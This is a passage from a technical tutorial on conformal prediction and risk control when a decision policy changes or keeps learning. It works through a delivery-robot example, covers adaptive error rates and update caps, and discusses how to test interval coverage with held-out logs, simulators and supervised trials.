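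Suppose a fault in the map makes the model predict costs 15 too low for one delivery in five, although these deliveries are no different from the rest. After calibration, half of the affected deliveries exceed their bound of 7.7, while none of the others exceeds its bound of 22.7, so marginal coverage is exactly 90 percent. If the operator runs only deliveries whose bound is within a limit of 8, that leaves only the affected ones, and 48 percent of them cost more than 8.

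The failure rate among episodes that pass the filter can be as high as α divided by the share that pass. With an error rate α of 10 percent and one episode in five passing, the maximum is 50 percent, so the example is close to the worst case.

The operator can fix this by calibrating after the selection. The operator uses one part of the log to decide which contexts pass the filter, then calibrates on the deliveries in those contexts from a separate part. In the example, the new bound for the affected deliveries is 17.1, so the operator learns that they are not cheap. But filtering again on the new bounds would bring the problem back.

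Some filters depend on more than one episode's context. For example, an operator might run the ten deliveries with the lowest bounds among the fifty requested each day. When deliveries are exchangeable, a new delivery that the rule picks is equally likely to be any of the pooled deliveries that the rule would have picked in its place. The operator can therefore swap each logged delivery with the new one, check whether the rule would pick the logged delivery in the new position, and calibrate only on those that pass. After a change of policy, these deliveries also need their usual weights. If the rule depends on logged outcomes, the operator has to repeat the check for each candidate outcome of the new delivery.

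### One log, one coverage rate

A given log produces one bound with one fixed coverage rate, which may be above or below 90 percent. That rate is the share of new scores below the threshold, which is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores. If the policy does not change and the scores have no ties, the rate has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

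With 1,000 cases, k is 901. Coverage averages 90 percent across logs, with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, and about one log in ten gives a bound that covers less than 88.8 percent. With the 19 deliveries in the first example, the standard deviation is 6.5 points, and 8 percent of logs give a bound that covers less than 80 percent.

Vovk derives the same probabilities from the binomial distribution. With 1,000 cases, 99 scores lie above the threshold. The bound covers less than 88.8 percent only if at most 99 of the logged scores fall in the region that should contain 11.2 percent of them, which is 112 on average. He also gives a simpler formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most

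α + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 1,000 cases and 90 percent confidence, this guarantees a coverage of 86.6 percent, so it is safe but pessimistic.

A change of policy makes coverage vary more. With outcome weights and 1,000 deliveries, the coverage of the robot's bound has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Calculating it from the effective sample size of 590 gives only 1.2, which is too low because the deliveries that determine the bound are the rare expensive ones, which have the largest weights. For the wet-day bound, which depends on about 100 logged deliveries, the standard deviation is more than 5 points.

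### Off-policy bounds for the log in hand

Taufiq and colleagues left this variation under a change of policy to future work, and Wan and colleagues later addressed it. They aim for an interval that covers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the target policy's outcomes, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the logs. They construct it in four steps.

1. Thin the log by rejection sampling, so that the remaining cases are independent draws from the target policy.
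2. Fit the quantiles on one part of these cases, and compute the quantile scores of the M cases in the other part.
3. Find the largest k such that a binomial variable with M trials and success probability ε is at most k with a probability of δ or less.
4. Use the (M − k)-th smallest score as the threshold, so that k scores lie above it. If no k qualifies, the threshold is infinite.

An earlier draft of the paper, *PAC Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025), explains why this works. For the robot, the threshold that fails exactly 10 percent of the time is 17.1. Rejection sampling keeps about 286 of 1,000 deliveries, and all 286 can be used for calibration because the score is the cost. On average, 28.6 of them cost more than 17.1. For 90 percent confidence, k is 21, so the bound is too low only if at most 21 of the deliveries cost more than 17.1, which has a probability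 of 7.6 percent.

| Bound from 286 selected deliveries | Rank of the threshold | Typical bound | Logs for which it covers at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 259 | 17.2 | 58% |
| 90% confidence | 265 | 17.8 | 92% |
| 99% confidence | 270 | 18.3 | 99.4% |

For the robot, the extra confidence raises the bound by only about 0.6 and reduces the share of logs with insufficient coverage from 42 to 8 percent. At ε = 0.1, the method needs 22 selected cases to give a finite bound with 90 percent confidence, and 44 with 99 percent confidence. Using Vovk's simpler formula to adjust the level of ordinary conformal prediction would require 116 and 231.

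Wan and colleagues also prove that the interval is not too cautious when the log is large enough. If the scores have no ties, the probability of covering at least 1 − ε exceeds 1 − δ by at most C/√n, where C depends on ε, δ, the share of cases used for calibration and the largest ratio of target to logging probability. But C is so large for the robot that, with half of the selected cases used for calibration and 90 percent confidence, the limit stays above 100 percent until the log contains about 1.7 million deliveries. The table is a better guide to ordinary logs.

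If the analyst has to estimate the logging policy, the share of outcomes that the theorem guarantees the intervals will cover falls by the error in the weights, but the confidence stays at 1 − δ.

Wan and colleagues simulated a continuous action with an 80 percent coverage target. They used 2,000 logged cases, half of them for calibration, and compared confidence levels of 50, 75, 90 and 99 percent over 1,000 runs. The intervals grew only moderately with the confidence level, as the formula predicts. With exact ratios, about 500 calibration cases would remain after selection, and the threshold for 99 percent confidence would then typically cover 84 percent of outcomes, only four points above the target. The paper reports coverage only in a plot. Because a neural network estimated the logging policy, the theorem no longer guarantees the full 80 percent.

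This guarantee still averages over contexts, so the robot's bound could have 99 percent confidence and be wrong on most wet days. It also covers only single decisions, and Wan and colleagues leave longer episodes to future work.

### Small misses and catastrophic ones

The coverage rate for one log is the long-run fraction of deliveries that stay below the bound. If the operator runs 10,000 deliveries with a 90 percent bound built from 1,000 logged deliveries, about 1,000 will exceed it. The count will typically differ from 1,000 by about 170, because the bound varies from log to log. Ten deliveries in a row will all stay below a 90 percent bound only about 35 percent of the time. An operator who needs all ten to stay below their bounds with 90 percent probability can use a 99 percent bound for each, since the ten chances of exceeding a bound then add up to at most 10 percent.

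Coverage also counts every miss equally. The robot's misses are small, because a delivery that costs more than 17.1 can cost at most 20. The crashing robot's 90 percent bound of 0 is just as valid, but its misses cost 1,000 each.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe in their introduction to the field, limits the average size of a loss instead of the frequency of misses. The analyst chooses a loss that shrinks, or at least never grows, as some setting λ increases. For an operator who sets aside a reserve of λ for each delivery, the loss can be the shortfall, meaning the amount by which the cost exceeds λ. The method uses the smallest λ for which

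[ L_1(λ) + ··· + L_n(λ) + L_max(λ) ] / (n + 1) ≤ a,

where L_i(λ) is the loss on logged case i, L_max(λ) is the largest possible loss and a is the highest acceptable average. The expected loss on a new case is then at most a.

The proof follows the one for coverage. If the operator knew the new cost, they could choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below a. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case's expected loss at this λ would be at most a. The rule replaces the unknown loss with the largest possible one, which can only raise λ, and raising λ cannot increase the loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes ordinary conformal prediction.

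After a change of policy, each loss is multiplied by its weight, and the total weight replaces n + 1. Under the target policy, the robot's usual reserve of 17.1 falls short by an average of 0.14 per delivery. To keep the average shortfall to at most 0.1, the operator needs a reserve of 17.6. With a typical log of 1,000 deliveries, the method gives a slightly higher reserve, 17.7, because it assumes that the next delivery will need 20.

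Suppose the crashing robot's policy stays the same and the operator accepts an average shortfall of 1. A reserve of 0 has an average shortfall of 10. With a long log, risk control sets a reserve of 900. With a log of 100 deliveries and no crashes, it sets almost the same reserve, 899, because it counts the unknown delivery as a crash. Risk control does better here than the normal approximation only because the operator specified that a crash can cost 1,000, which could not be learned from a log without crashes.

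## When the policy keeps learning after deployment

The guarantees so far apply to a target policy that stays fixed after the operator chooses it. But many systems keep updating their policy from its own results. For example, a delivery robot could revise its route probabilities every night using that day's costs.

### What an update breaks

An update changes the target policy, so a bound set earlier can lose coverage. Suppose the operator set the bound of 17.1 when the policy took the fast route 70 percent of the time, and learning has since raised that share to 90 percent. The share of deliveries above 17.1 is now 0.9 × 1/7, or about 13 percent, so the bound covers 87 percent of deliveries instead of 90. The correct bound is about 17.8. The loss of coverage is small here because 17.1 was close to the highest possible cost of 20.

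The log also ends up containing data from several policies. Suppose it holds 1,000 deliveries from a version that took the fast route 20 percent of the time and 1,000 from the version that took it 70 percent of the time. Matching the 90 percent version requires a weight of about 2 for costs above 10 and 0.71 for lower costs, relative to the pooled log. An operator who assumes the whole log came from the 70 percent version would use 1.29 and 0.85. The resulting bound of about 16.7 covers only 85 percent of the 90 percent version's costs.

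The hardest problem is that each new policy depends on earlier data. Suppose a robot has 50 routes with identical cost distributions, and the log holds 19 deliveries on each. The learning rule switches to the route whose 18th smallest cost is lowest, and the operator uses that cost as the 90 percent bound. The weights are exactly right, because deliveries on the chosen route get equal weight and all others get zero. But the bound covers only about 70 percent of new deliveries on average, because the rule picked a route whose logged costs happened to be low. Recomputing the bound from 19 fresh deliveries on the chosen route would bring average coverage back to 90 percent.

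There are several possible repairs, which differ in what they need and what they promise.

| Repair | What it needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and recalibrate each version | Calibration cases that did not influence the update | The stated coverage for that version |
| Weight by the history of policies | The probabilities of every past policy, and of the policies that reordered data would have produced | The stated coverage at each step, if the weights are exact |
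| Bound the loss of coverage | A limit on how far the data have drifted | A lower floor on coverage |
| Adjust the error rate after each outcome | The outcome of every episode | The stated miss rate over many episodes |
| Cap the size of the update | A trusted policy and a log of its results | A limit on the average loss |

### Freezing each version

The simplest fix is to stop learning, run the frozen policy and calibrate on its own episodes. These episodes are exchangeable with the next one, so 9 are enough for a finite 90 percent bound.

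The operator can also calibrate a new version of the policy before it runs, using weighted cases from an older version, provided the update did not use those cases. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works. Once the training half of the data is fixed, the model learned from it is fixed too. The calibration half is then independent of the new case, so the problem is an ordinary change of policy.

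Smaller policy updates require less logged data. A finite 90 percent bound requires about 12 logged deliveries on average when the policy moves from 70 to 90 percent fast routes, and about 41 when it moves from 20 to 90 percent.

The drawback is that episodes used to train the next version can't also be used to calibrate it. One solution is to assign each new episode to training or calibration by a coin flip, which roughly halves the data available for learning. The operator also has to decide when to freeze the policy without looking at the calibration results, because freezing it whenever the bound looks low would again favor logs that gave a low bound by chance.

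Even when the policy is frozen, its surroundings can change in response to it. For example, other drivers may start to avoid streets that the robot uses. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies predictors whose deployment changes the data in this way. It considers retraining that approaches a stable point, where the predictor is the best one for the data it produces. If the final predictor is within ε of that point, calibration on held-out data gives the stated coverage at the stable point, up to the usual finite-sample term and a loss of order Lε, where L measures how much the data change when the predictor changes.

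### Weights that account for learning

An operator with too little data to split can correct for the dependence directly. Fannjiang and colleagues call this situation feedback covariate shift. The logged data are independent draws from one distribution and determine how the next input is chosen, while the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. For a policy, the input is the context and the action together, so the interval is for the outcome of an action the policy has already chosen.

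Ordinary weights compare the new policy with the logging policy. The corrected weights also allow for the fact that different data would have produced a different policy. For each logged case i and each candidate outcome y of the new case, the analyst swaps the two, so that the new case joins the log and case i becomes the one to predict. The weight is

w_i ∝ π_D(i,y)(a_i | x_i) / πb(a_i | x_i),

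where D(i,y) is the log after the swap and π_D(i,y) is the policy that the learning rule would produce from it. The new case keeps its ordinary weight, because the actual log produced the actual policy.

A logged case therefore loses weight if it helped produce the current policy. In the example with 50 routes, some of the cheap deliveries on the winning route lose their weight, because the learning rule would have chosen another route without them.

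Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the resulting set covers the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α for any sample size, provided that the learning rule ignores the order of the data and never produces a policy that takes actions the logging policy could not take. If the learning rule is stable, meaning that replacing one case barely changes the policy, the corrected weights are close to the ordinary ones.

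Retraining takes most of the computation. With n logged cases and m candidate outcomes, the analyst has to fit (n + 1) × m models, or about 100,000 for 1,000 cases and 100 candidates. Ridge regression and Gaussian process regression need only n + 1 fits because their predictions are linear in the candidate outcome.

Fannjiang and colleagues developed the method for protein design. In each test, they trained a regression model on 96 to 384 measured proteins, then sampled a new protein with a probability that rose exponentially with its predicted brightness. All 8,192 possible variants had measurements, so they could check every proposal. They repeated each setting 2,000 times. They recommend using the intervals to choose how aggressively the algorithm should pursue high predictions.

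### Many rounds of learning

The method above handles one update. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends it to a policy that changes after every episode. Suppose n cases come from a fixed policy and the learning rule then chooses t more actions, the last of which is the one to predict. The probability that case i is the new one is

P(the new case is z_i, given the pile) = Σ_{orderings with z_i last} R(ordering) / Σ_{all orderings} R(ordering).

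R is the product of the probabilities of all the actions in that order, each under the policy that the learning rule would have produced after seeing only the cases before it. Weighted exchangeability is no longer necessary, because the formula holds for any joint distribution with a density. The outcome distributions cancel as before, and the operator knows the other factors because they come from its own learning rule.

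The exact sum is impractical because there are too many orderings. For 1,000 initial cases and five learning steps, the computation grows with 1,001 × 1,002 × ... × 1,005, or about 10^15. The paper therefore keeps only the factors from the last d steps, which reduces the figure to about a million for d = 2 and a billion for d = 3. With this change, the weights are approximate and the coverage guarantee no longer strictly applies.

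The approximation worked well in the paper's simulations. In one protein-design test with a neural network, the first model had 32 training and 32 calibration cases. Over 10 design steps and 500 repetitions, weights with d = 3 or 4 kept coverage at the target, while coverage fell below it with no weights or with weights for a single update. Some of the intervals were infinite because the algorithm moved too far from its data, but limiting this movement made them finite without losing coverage.

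Another test used active learning, which selects the data points a model is most uncertain about. With d = 3, coverage averaged over 350 repetitions stayed at the target for 70 steps.

These tests used regression models that are quick to refit. For a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, the operator would have to work out which policy the training would have produced from reordered data, which is unrealistic for a log of any substantial size.

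### A floor that needs no history

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* takes a different approach, which leaves the shift uncorrected and limits the damage. The analyst gives each logged case a weight w_i between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and the new case a weight of 1. The coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ_i w_i · d_i / (w_1 + ··· + w_n + 1),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the sequence of scores as it is and the sequence after case i and the new case change places. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases.

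Suppose the share of fast routes rises by 0.1 percentage points with every delivery, from 20 to 70 percent over a log of 500 deliveries, on a schedule fixed in advance. With equal weights, a 90 percent bound has a guaranteed coverage of only 65 percent, and its actual coverage is about 84 percent. If the weights instead shrink by 2 percent with each delivery back in time, the guarantee rises to 85 percent, but the effective sample size falls from 500 to about 99.

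These weights don't depend on any policy's probabilities, so the method also works when the operator knows only that recent cases are more relevant. If the data are exchangeable, the coverage is still at least 1 − α. The drift may lower or raise coverage, and the bound doesn't indicate which.

When a policy learns from its own outcomes, the cases become dependent, so the shortcut for independent cases doesn't apply. The general formula still holds, but to use it the operator has to know how much swapping two deliveries changes the distribution of the whole sequence. The operator can't estimate this from a log, because the log contains the sequence only once.

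### Adjusting the error rate as outcomes arrive

Another option is to watch how often the intervals fail and correct them as they go. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this with a single number, the error rate α_t used for the interval at step t. After each outcome it changes by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. With a target of 10 percent and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss.

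The guarantee follows from three steps.

1. If α_t falls below 0, the interval contains every outcome, so it can't miss and α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the interval is empty, so it must miss and α_t falls. Hence α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up all the updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(Tα − total misses). The average miss rate over T episodes therefore differs from α by exactly (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(Tγ).
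3. By step 1, the size of this difference is at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(Tγ).

With a starting level of 10 percent and γ = 0.005, the limit is 0.905/(0.005T). The average miss rate is therefore within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 episodes and within about 1.8 after 10,000. For fewer than about 180 episodes, the limit is above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

No step of the argument uses probability, so the result holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if the policy learns, the weather changes and the people around the robot react to it.

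The robot usually does better than the worst case. Suppose the operator switches from 20 to 70 percent fast routes but keeps using the old log without weights. To reach the correct bound of 17.1, α_t must fall from 10 percent to about 2.9 percent, which takes about 14 extra misses by the formula in step 2. The miss rate over 1,000 deliveries is then about 11.4 percent. But the extra misses come early, so about 13 of the first 50 deliveries exceed their bound instead of the expected 5.

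This shows the method's main weakness for a risky policy, which is that it learns only from misses. The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular episode. Even the useless method described earlier, which returns either every outcome or none, would satisfy the guarantee. Marginal coverage, by contrast, applies to each new episode before it starts. In the active learning test described above, adaptive conformal inference lost coverage during the 70 steps.

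A larger step size γ makes the method react faster but also makes the intervals fluctuate more. For a simplified model of a changing environment, Gibbs and Candès derive √(2δ) as a good choice of γ, where δ is the average change per step in the ideal error rate. If δ is 0.0001, this gives about 0.014. They used 0.005 in their tests.

One test predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks. With a fixed error rate, coverage drifted far from 90 percent for several of them, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to the target for all 12. Another test predicted vote totals in about 3,000 US counties in the order of their time zones, and again only the adaptive version kept its coverage when the time zone changed. In the stock test, coverage also swung much more widely when the score did not divide errors by the predicted volatility.

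Each update requires an observed outcome. The robot's outcome is available within the hour, but a patient's may take years, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes to future work. Later methods handle outcomes that are only sometimes observed. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) treats each candidate threshold as an option in a bandit problem. It shows that any algorithm whose total loss stays close to that of the best fixed threshold also reaches the target coverage in the long run. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers the case where the true outcome is observed only with a fixed probability.

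### Adaptive intervals in safe reinforcement learning

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) applies this rule to a robot that learns to move among pedestrians. The method runs several adaptive predictors with different step sizes at once, so it doesn't have to pick one γ, and uses them to measure uncertainty about where people will walk. The robot then learns from a reward, with a limit on its safety cost.

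*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses adaptive intervals to tighten a constraint that must hold with a set probability. The paper mistakenly says that raising the error rate after a success enlarges the region, but by its own formula a higher error rate shrinks it.

Guarantees of this kind usually apply to individual steps rather than whole episodes. With a long-run miss rate of 10 percent per step, a 30-step episode contains three misses on average. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) therefore constrains the CVaR of a whole episode.

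*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the rule to decide when a system should switch from its task policy to a fallback policy. The share of steps on which the task policy's action leads to a state that a learned model rates as unsafe is at most α plus a term that vanishes over time. The model's ratings can be wrong, and the paper does not certify that the fallback policy is safe.

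*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a version for choosing which settings of a system to try next. A running total goes up after each safety violation and down otherwise, and a higher total shrinks the set of settings the algorithm may try. As in step 2 of the proof above, the total depends only on the starting value and the gap between the actual and allowed violation rates. The algorithm becomes more cautious only after violations happen.

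### Limiting the size of an update

Instead of repairing the interval after each update, the operator can restrict the update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) does this for a robot whose plans affect how others move. It calibrates a safety distance q_j under the current policy π_j, and requires the next plan to keep a distance of

r_{j+1} = q_j + c · ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖,

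where the last factor is the largest difference between the two policies and c limits how much a change of policy can raise the score. If q_j is 1.5 meters, c is 4 and the policies differ by at most 0.05, the next plan has to keep 1.7 meters away.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset and explicitly assumes that, from the same starting point, the score under one policy never exceeds the score under the other by more than a fixed amount. This is reasonable when small changes to the controller shift its path only slightly. It is useless for the delivery robot, because switching one delivery from the slow route to the fast one can raise that delivery's cost by up to 20.

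*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the change in probabilities. The paper starts from the problem that estimating the risk of many candidate policies from a trusted policy's log, then deploying the boldest one that looks safe, favors candidates whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Choosing a policy by its conformal interval has the same flaw.

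Their method caps how much more likely an action may become under the new policy than under the trusted one. The capped policy is

π_β(a | x) ∝ min{ π_new(a | x), β · π_safe(a | x) }.

A very small β gives the trusted policy, and a large β gives the new one. The loss can be anything with an upper limit B, such as a loss of 1 if a delivery costs more than 10 and 0 otherwise. The operator then finds the cap as follows.

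1. Start with the smallest cap.
2. Weight each logged case by the ratio of its probability under the capped policy to its probability under the policies that produced the log.
3. Compute the weighted average loss, counting the unknown next case as a loss of B with the largest weight it could have.
4. If the result is at most α, move to the next larger cap. Otherwise stop, and use the last cap that passed.

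Suppose the robot's trusted policy takes the fast route 20 percent of the time and the new one takes it 70 percent of the time. The cost then exceeds 10 in 10 percent of deliveries under the trusted policy and 35 percent under the new one, and the operator will accept 20 percent. At β = 1, the formula gives the fast route min{0.7, 0.2} = 0.2 and the slow route min{0.3, 0.8} = 0.3. After normalizing, the capped policy takes the fast route 0.2/0.5 = 40 percent of the time. Half of those fast deliveries cost more than 10, so the overall rate is 20 percent, equal to the operator's limit.

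With a typical log of 1,000 deliveries, the cap is 0.99 and the share of fast routes is just under 40 percent. With a typical log of 20 deliveries, the cap is at most 0.6 and the share is 29 percent, because the unknown next case has more weight.

The robot can sample from the capped policy without computing it. It draws a route from the new policy, always accepts a slow one, and accepts a fast one with probability β × 0.2/0.7, or 29 percent when β is 1. If it rejects the route, it draws again.

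This extends the risk control described earlier, where raising a setting λ could never increase the loss. Here the setting changes which actions the policy takes, and the average loss may go up and down as the cap rises. Searching upward from the safe end and stopping at the first failure partly deals with this. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

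where ε limits the average relative change in the cap when one logged case replaces another. For the robot with 1,000 deliveries, the extra term is roughly one percentage point, so the guarantee is about 21 percent instead of 20.

The guarantee requires a trusted policy whose true average loss is at most α, exact policy probabilities, and an unchanging mix of contexts. Like marginal coverage, it holds only on average, so it doesn't ensure that a particular action is safe. It also assumes exact weights, which involve the same sums over orderings as before. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so the only evidence for this practical version comes from their tests.

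In one test, a model selected data points to add to its training set, using three datasets about robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. Some points were off limits, and the method kept the share of violations at the 20 percent target while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the limit on violations.

The other test used a small language model with 14 million parameters to propose sequences of 32 symbols, a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Many sequences are infeasible. After several rounds of learning without a cap, more than 80 percent of the proposals were infeasible. The cap kept the rate near the chosen limit, and with limits above 60 percent the model did slightly better than it did without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer trials. A limit of 60 percent makes sense when a failure only wastes a trial, but an operator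 would accept only a much lower limit for deliveries or patients.

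## Testing an interval before relying on it

An operator can't verify most of the assumptions behind the coverage guarantees, such as exact weights or a log with no missing causes. Several tests can still expose a bad interval before anyone depends on it. The easiest tests to run need only the existing log, but they miss the most important errors. Better tests need a second log, a simulator or a trial run of the new policy.

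### Setting the target policy equal to the logging policy

The operator first sets the target policy equal to the logging policy, holds out some logged episodes, builds 90 percent intervals from the rest and counts how many held-out outcomes fall inside. The share should be close to 90 percent. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 held-out ones, its standard deviation is about 1.3 points, so anything from 87 to 93 percent is consistent with chance. A larger gap suggests a fault in the procedure, such as calibration cases that leaked into the model fitting.

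All the true weights equal 1 in this test, so it can also check a fitted model of the logging policy, provided that the target uses the recorded probabilities. Suppose the operator's model gives the robot a 30 percent chance of taking the fast route, but the recorded probability is 20 percent. The outcome weights are then 1.06 for costs up to 10 and 0.67 for higher ones, and the bound from a long log is 9.6, which covers only 87 percent of costs. If the probabilities were not recorded and the operator also uses the fitted model as the target, the weights cancel to exactly 1. The bound is then 10 and covers 90 percent, so the test does not reveal the model's error.

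Passing this test is necessary, but it proves little about how an interval will perform under a new policy. In the four-action simulation by Taufiq and colleagues, unweighted conformal prediction and direct sampling from the outcome model both passed, but their intervals covered too few outcomes under the largest policy change.

Coverage can be much worse for actions that the logging policy rarely chooses. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied intervals that adjust their error rate after each outcome. Coverage of the logged outcomes stayed at its target. But when the logging policy could choose an action as rarely as once in a thousand rounds, a nominal 90 percent interval covered only about 42 percent of the outcomes that the worst-covered action would have produced if it had been chosen in every round.

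### Why weighted tests on the log can hide an error

To estimate coverage under the target policy from the log alone, the operator can weight the held-out cases:

estimated coverage = Σ ŵ_i · 1(Y_i lies in the interval) / Σ ŵ_i.

As the held-out data grow, this estimate approaches the coverage under the distribution that the weights imply, which is the true coverage if the weights are exact. The interval was calibrated for that same distribution, so if the weights are wrong, it will tend to pass the test even when its true coverage is too low.

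An operator who mistakes 20 percent for 30 percent gets a bound of 16.05 from a long log. Using the weighted test, the operator would estimate the bound's coverage at 90 percent, but its true coverage is 86 percent. An operator who forgot the weights would get a bound of 10, with an estimated coverage of 90 percent and a true coverage of 65 percent. More data would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

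The test is more useful if its weights don't share the error in the weights used to build the bound. Suppose the logging probabilities are on record, and the operator builds the bound with outcome weights from the faulty cost model described earlier, which lowers the bound to 16.4. Weighting the held-out cases by the recorded action ratios gives an estimated coverage of 88 percent, which is correct. But the action weights are noisier. With 1,000 held-out deliveries the standard error is about 1.9 points, so the operator needs several thousand to reliably detect the gap between 88 percent and the target coverage.

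Qiao and colleagues use the same kind of weighting to count misses for each action. They divide each observed miss by the probability that the logging policy would choose that action, and prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate if the probability is exact. They also give a doubly robust version for estimated probabilities. Neither estimate is reliable if an unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

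### The short-video study

The largest real-data test of these methods, by Zhang and colleagues, used an online experiment with two million daily users of a short-video platform. The first time a user opens the app each day, a pop-up window can recommend the search function. Some users find the pop-up annoying, so the company wants to show it only to a subgroup. The outcome is how often the user searches afterwards, and the company knows the logging probabilities.

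Zhang and colleagues learned a pop-up policy from half of the data and tested the intervals on the other half, so the policy did not depend on the test data. They divided the second half into ten parts, built 90 percent intervals from nine and measured coverage on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been held out once.

| Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Matching with the pseudo-policy | 91.0% |
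| Matching, repeated draws | 90.5% |
| Importance weighting | 89.6% |
| Importance weighting, repeated draws | 90.4% |

Zhang and colleagues do not explain in the paper or its appendices how they obtained outcomes under the learned policy for the held-out users, and the meaning of these figures depends on how they did so. The experiment recorded only what each user did after the action the logging policy chose.

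They may have selected or weighted the held-out users to match the learned policy. Because the logging probabilities are known, this would give a fair estimate of coverage under that policy. They may instead have counted all held-out users equally, which would measure coverage under the logging policy. In the robot example, counting everyone equally would put the coverage of the correct bound, 17.1, at 97 percent instead of 90. In the app, both methods could give about 90 percent if the pop-up hardly changes how often people search.

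The study is therefore good evidence that the procedure runs properly on large, heavy-tailed data, but weaker evidence that it corrects for a change of policy. It also can't show what happens when the weights are wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't report the lengths of these intervals or the number of held-out users. If the test used all one million users in the second half, chance would move the coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and something else would have to explain the 89.6 percent coverage.

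### Predicting one known policy from another's log

An operator who has logs from two policies can use one log to build intervals for the other policy, then count how many of that policy's recorded outcomes they contain. Because those outcomes came from the target policy itself, the count needs no weights and can reveal errors in the weights used to build the intervals.

*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides data that suit this design. For seven days in 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each impression to either a policy that recommended items uniformly at random or one that learned from clicks. The dataset has about 26 million records, each with the probability of the recommendation. Saito and colleagues use it to test estimates of a policy's average, by predicting one policy's click rate from the other's log and comparing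 the prediction with the actual rate.

The data are less useful for testing prediction intervals because the outcome is a click, and fewer than 1 percent of impressions lead to one. A prediction set that contains only "no click" covers more than 99 percent of outcomes under either policy, regardless of the weights. The test requires an outcome that varies more, such as the amount a customer spends.

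Random assignment gives both policies the same mix of customers in the same week. If the operator compares this year's log with last year's, a failure may come from the weights or from a change in the customers.

The result also applies only to the pair of policies tested. Suppose the robot has a second log from a policy that took the fast route 40 percent of the time. With action weights, predicting that policy's costs from the original log leaves an effective sample of 80 percent, compared with 39 percent for the planned policy. The interval could pass this easier test and still fail for the planned policy.

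*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) studies systems that use the intervals to choose an action. Suppose the operator builds a 90 percent interval for each of two routes and picks the route whose interval has the better worst case. Each interval misses 10 percent of the time, but the rule favors intervals that are too optimistic, so the interval for the chosen route can miss up to 20 percent of the time. The test therefore has to apply the decision rule and count only the outcomes of the routes the rule chooses.

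### A simulator with known answers

A simulator can run the target policy as often as the operator likes, so coverage is easy to measure. Testing one interval on 10,000 fresh episodes gives its coverage to within about 0.6 percentage points, but measuring how much coverage varies from log to log takes many simulated logs. Wan and colleagues simulated 10,000 logs and tested each interval on 10,000 new cases to find how often coverage fell between 80 and 85 percent when they aimed for at least 80 percent.

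The operator can also use a simulator to find the source of a failure. If the intervals cover 90 percent of returns with the true weights but 84 percent with estimated ones, the error comes from estimating the weights. If they cover too little even with the true weights, the fault is probably in the code. The operator can then violate an assumption on purpose, for instance by leaving the weather out of the log, and measure how much coverage drops.

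A simulator contains only the causes that its designer included. If it was fitted to the log of the dispatcher who avoids the fast route in the rain, and that log doesn't record the weather, it will generate only dry-day costs for the fast route. Intervals that pass a test in this simulator can still fail when the new policy takes the fast route in the rain.

### A small supervised trial

In a supervised trial, the operator runs the new policy for a limited number of episodes with someone ready to step in. The operator records each interval before its episode starts and counts how many returns fall outside their intervals. Like the test with a second log, this count needs no weights and no simulator, and it tests the policy that the operator plans to run.

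The number of episodes needed depends on the smallest shortfall in coverage that matters. The table is for a 90 percent interval, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the shortfall.

| True coverage | Episodes needed | Episodes needed if the shortfall affects only a group of one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 70 | about 700 |
| 85% | about 250 | about 2,500 |
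| 88% | about 1,500 | about 15,000 |

The table uses n = [(1.645 √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 √(c(1 − c))) / (0.9 − c)]², where n is the number of episodes and c is the true coverage. Over 250 episodes, an interval with 90 percent coverage misses 25 times on average, and one with 85 percent coverage misses 37.5 times. Raising an alarm at 33 or more misses gives roughly the stated error rates.

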